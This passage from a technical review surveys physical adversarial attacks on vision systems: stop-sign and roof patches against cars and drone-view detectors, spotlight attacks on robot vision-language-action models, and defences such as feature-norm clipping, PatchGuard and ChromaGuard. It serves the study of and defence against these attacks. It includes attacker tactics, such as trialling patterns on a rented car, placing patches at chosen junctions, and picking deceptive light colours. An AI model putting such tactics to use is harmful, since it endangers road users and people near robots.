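In *Seeing isn't Believing*, the attack that hides a sign succeeded in about three times as many frames as the attack that creates a false one. The formula reverses this order when success is counted per approach, giving 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for the false sign. The car tests covered only hiding, but the reversal fits the result by Sato and colleagues, in which a Tesla often displayed printed pictures as stop signs.

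Memory explains the car results less well than the formula would lead us to expect. C1 had no lasting memory and still resisted every attack, while both successful attacks were on C2, which did have lasting memory. Poor transfer to an unknown detector may explain most of the failures. The low speed also helped the cars resist the attacks. At 5 miles an hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m before the sign, compared with under four seconds at 30 miles an hour, so each attack had to keep working about six times as long as it would in normal traffic.

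### Two results from the air

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest failure of patches in the field. A drone followed a Jeep around a desert property in California and filmed 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (122 m). The team put 4-by-4-foot (1.2 m) patches on the Jeep's roof and others on the ground, and ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the footage. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

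The same kind of patch had worked well on image files. On a detector adapted to aerial photographs of cars, a large patch reduced the mean average precision from 0.45 to 0.00, while a random pattern reduced it only to 0.27. The patch also worked when the researchers pasted it into pictures of the desert, so the background was not the problem. In close-up phone photographs, printed patches produced many false detections and a white wall produced none, which shows that the prints could affect the detector.

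Scale is the most likely cause. In the satellite images used for one of the patches, each pixel covers 30 cm of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents an object 48 m across. The printed patch was about 40 times smaller. Hartnett and colleagues used random transformations for only one patch, and these at most doubled or halved its size. In a digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect.

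The study shows that a patch can fail badly when the attacker doesn't prepare it for the right scale. It gives weaker support for the paper's conclusion that adversarial examples pose no serious threat to overhead detection. The detectors were also poorly matched to the scene, and one labelled the Jeep a building in a close view. The researchers judged the physical results partly by eye and acknowledge that other attacks might work.

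A better-prepared attack did work from the air. Woo and Lee credit their table of physical results to an earlier paper, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* by Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), and the scores and frame counts in the two papers are identical. The trials in sun and shade therefore come from the 2021 paper, and the two papers count as one field experiment.

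Du and colleagues optimised each patch on hundreds of photographs of the street or car park where they later used it, taken from the same height. They matched the digital patch to its printed size and varied its scale, rotation, brightness and contrast. They knew the detector's parameters. Patches on the roofs of moving cars in the street lowered the detector's average score by 66% and 71%.

The physical trials did not include a random patch for comparison. This matters most in the car park, where a random patch had lowered the scores by 51% in the digital tests. The optimised prints lowered them by 49% and 25% on two cars in the sun and by 79% on a third in the shade, so covering part of the roof could explain the two weaker results. In the street, the random patch had lowered the digital scores by only 29%, while the printed roof patches lowered the physical scores by 66% to 80%, which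 is good evidence that the optimised patterns worked.

A lower score doesn't always make a detector miss a car. If the detector gives a car a score of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5, a 25% drop leaves the score at about 0.68, so it still reports the car.

The choice of measure also affects Woo and Lee's main advice on weather. They conclude that adding simulated rain, snow and fog during optimisation doesn't help the attacker, because patches optimised this way lowered the detector's score for each car by less. But in all six of their digital comparisons, these patches lowered the mean average precision further. The roof patch, for example, lowered it to 4.10% when optimised with weather and 5.98% when optimised without. The results don't support a general rule against simulating weather.

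### One place and one moment

The low success rates against commercial cars are averages that include patterns that worked poorly. A real attacker can rent the same model of car, try several patterns in an empty car park, and choose the best one. Against C2's stop-sign display, where the average success rate was 33%, an attacker doing this would have found a pattern that worked on every run. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also reports consistently fooling a commercial system in real driving, using altered signs made without access to the model.

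An attacker can also choose where to put a patch. A patch that works from 5% of all camera positions is harmless on most roads, but may be dangerous at a junction where every car passes through those positions. In AdvScene's driving scenes, moving the camera left often had a different effect from moving it right, so an average over both directions can hide a danger that exists on only one side.

Even an attack that the system eventually overcomes can cause a crash. For example, suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h processes ten frames a second and first has a clear view of a pedestrian 42 m ahead. A patch hides the pedestrian in the first 21 frames and then stops working. The car confirms the pedestrian at the 24th frame, when it has about 10 m left but needs about 14 m to stop on a dry road. A tester who checked only whether the car ever confirmed the pedestrian would count the patch as a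 failure, even though it worked in 70% of the 30 frames before the car reached the pedestrian. For moving vehicles, a tester should record the distance at which the system confirms the object, with and without the adversarial pattern.

To judge how serious the threat is, Hartnett and colleagues compare adversarial patches with other ways to make a car miss a stop sign, such as putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down. A patch gives the attacker an advantage only if it works better than these methods or if people are less likely to notice it.

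### Limiting a patch's influence inside the network

A defence against hiding attacks can work without restoring detection in every frame. In the table for the three-in-ten rule, lowering the share of hidden frames from 95% to 80% reduces the attack's success over 30 frames from 97% to 31%. Defending against false signs is harder, because a few remaining errors may be enough to confirm a false sign.

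Two defences from 2021 use the fact that a patch covers only part of the picture. Both are for image classifiers. Cheng Yu, Jiansheng Chen and colleagues found that patches made to work on any image usually produce unusually large values in the deeper feature maps. Their method, feature-norm clipping, treats the values at each position $i$ as a vector $\phi_i$ and shortens it if its length exceeds a limit $\tau$:

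$$\phi_i' = \phi_i \cdot \min\Big(1, \; \frac{\tau}{\|\phi_i\|}\Big)$$

Suppose a feature map has 100 positions and a patch controls five of them. Each of those five adds 40 points to the wrong class, and each of the other 95 adds one point to the correct class, so the wrong class wins 200 to 95. If clipping limits each position to three points, the correct class wins 95 to 15.

An adaptive attacker, who designs the pattern around the defence, can include the clipping step in the optimisation because clipping has a usable gradient. Yu and colleagues reported better resistance even to white-box patches. But clipping gives no guarantee, and an attacker can try to influence more positions with values just below the limit. In the example, the patch would need to control more than 25 positions, so a larger patch or a closer camera could defeat the defence.

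PatchGuard, by Chong Xiang and colleagues, limits the number of positions that a patch can reach. It uses a network in which each position in the last feature map depends on only a small area of the image. If this area is $r$ pixels wide and neighbouring positions are $s$ pixels apart, a patch $p$ pixels wide can affect at most

$$w = \Big\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \Big\rceil$$

positions in each direction. With $p = 32$, $r = 17$ and $s = 8$, this gives 6 by 6 positions. For an image 224 pixels wide, that is 36 of 676 positions, or about 5%. PatchGuard then removes the window with the most suspiciously strong evidence for each class before it compares the classes. For some images, it can prove that no single patch up to the chosen size will change a correct label.

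This proof holds against any adaptive attack that stays within the size limit. An attacker can exceed the limit with a larger patch or a second one, and a patch that starts within the limit may exceed it as the camera approaches. With the camera in the earlier example, a patch 30 cm wide is more than 32 pixels wide in the model's input once the camera is within about 3 m. The small areas also make the network less accurate on ordinary pictures, because it can't relate distant parts of an object to each other.

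### Robots that learned to ignore colour

Another defence is to train the model on pictures with varied colour and brightness. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, tested this defence on vision-language-action models, the kind of robot control model that Lu and colleagues attacked with a patch. They attacked with a spotlight instead, using a search algorithm to adjust its colour, brightness, height and beam angle to make a simulated robot fail and move as far as possible from its normal path.

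Without the defence, the SmolVLA model completed 58% to 89% of tasks in normal light, depending on the task set, and none under the optimised spotlight. Random spotlights lowered its success to between 8% and 22%, so a large part of its weakness was to unfamiliar light in general. After training on images with strong random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, it did almost as well under the spotlight as in normal light.

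When Watanabe and colleagues gave the models grey images, the undefended model's success rate fell to between 0% and 10%, but the defended one did about as well as in colour. The defended model had achieved its earlier result by learning to ignore colour, which it hardly needed for the simulated tasks. The researchers then tested a real robot arm on putting a ball in a bin and on choosing between a red and a blue ball.

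| Training of SmolVLA | Ball in bin, normal light | Ball in bin, spotlight | Red or blue ball, normal light | Red or blue ball, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added variation | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| All properties varied | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| ChromaGuard: all varied except hue | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

With all properties varied, the robot picked the right ball in 39 of 80 attempts in normal light and the wrong ball in 37, which is close to chance. Testing the defence on only the first task would not have revealed this.

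ChromaGuard solved the problem for SmolVLA but not for π0.5, the second model in the study. With ChromaGuard, π0.5 succeeded in 41 of 80 attempts in normal light and took the wrong ball in the other 39, again no better than guessing. Without ChromaGuard it did no better, succeeding 47.5% of the time, and the researchers suspect that its original training is the cause. ChromaGuard therefore preserves a model's use of colour only if the model already uses colour.

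The attacker in this study sets up one lamp and leaves it unchanged. Watanabe and colleagues did not test light that varies over time or responds to the robot's movements, so ChromaGuard's resistance to such attacks is unknown. On the real robot, they also limited the spotlight to red, green and blue. A more determined attacker could look for a colour of light that makes the two balls look alike to the camera, and training can't recover a difference that the image doesn't contain. The defended model also finds similar colours harder to tell apart. When it had to choose between red and pink objects, it succeeded 82.5% of the time in normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight.
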